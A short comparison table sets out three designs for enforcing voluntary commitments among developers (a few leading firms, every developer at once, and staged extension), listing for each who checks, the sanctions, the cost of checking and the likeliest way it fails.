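| Design | Who checks | Sanction | Cost of checking | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few leading firms | Auditors inside each company, board committees and the other signatories | Bad publicity, pressure from peers, or a deception case if customers were misled | High per company but manageable in total | Companies choose lenient auditors, and nobody acts on a bad report |
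| Every developer at once | Customers, insurers and officials who read standard forms, with audits of a random sample | Lost contracts or insurance; fines where a law applies to everyone | Low per company for forms, but too high in total for full audits | Companies file paperwork that few people read, and the riskiest developers don't sign |
| Staged extension | Quick tests for everyone, then auditors for each group that takes on heavier duties | Loss of signatory status and of any contracts that depend on it, or fines once a law takes effect | Rises with each stage | Organisers postpone the next stage, or developers avoid the tests that would trigger it |
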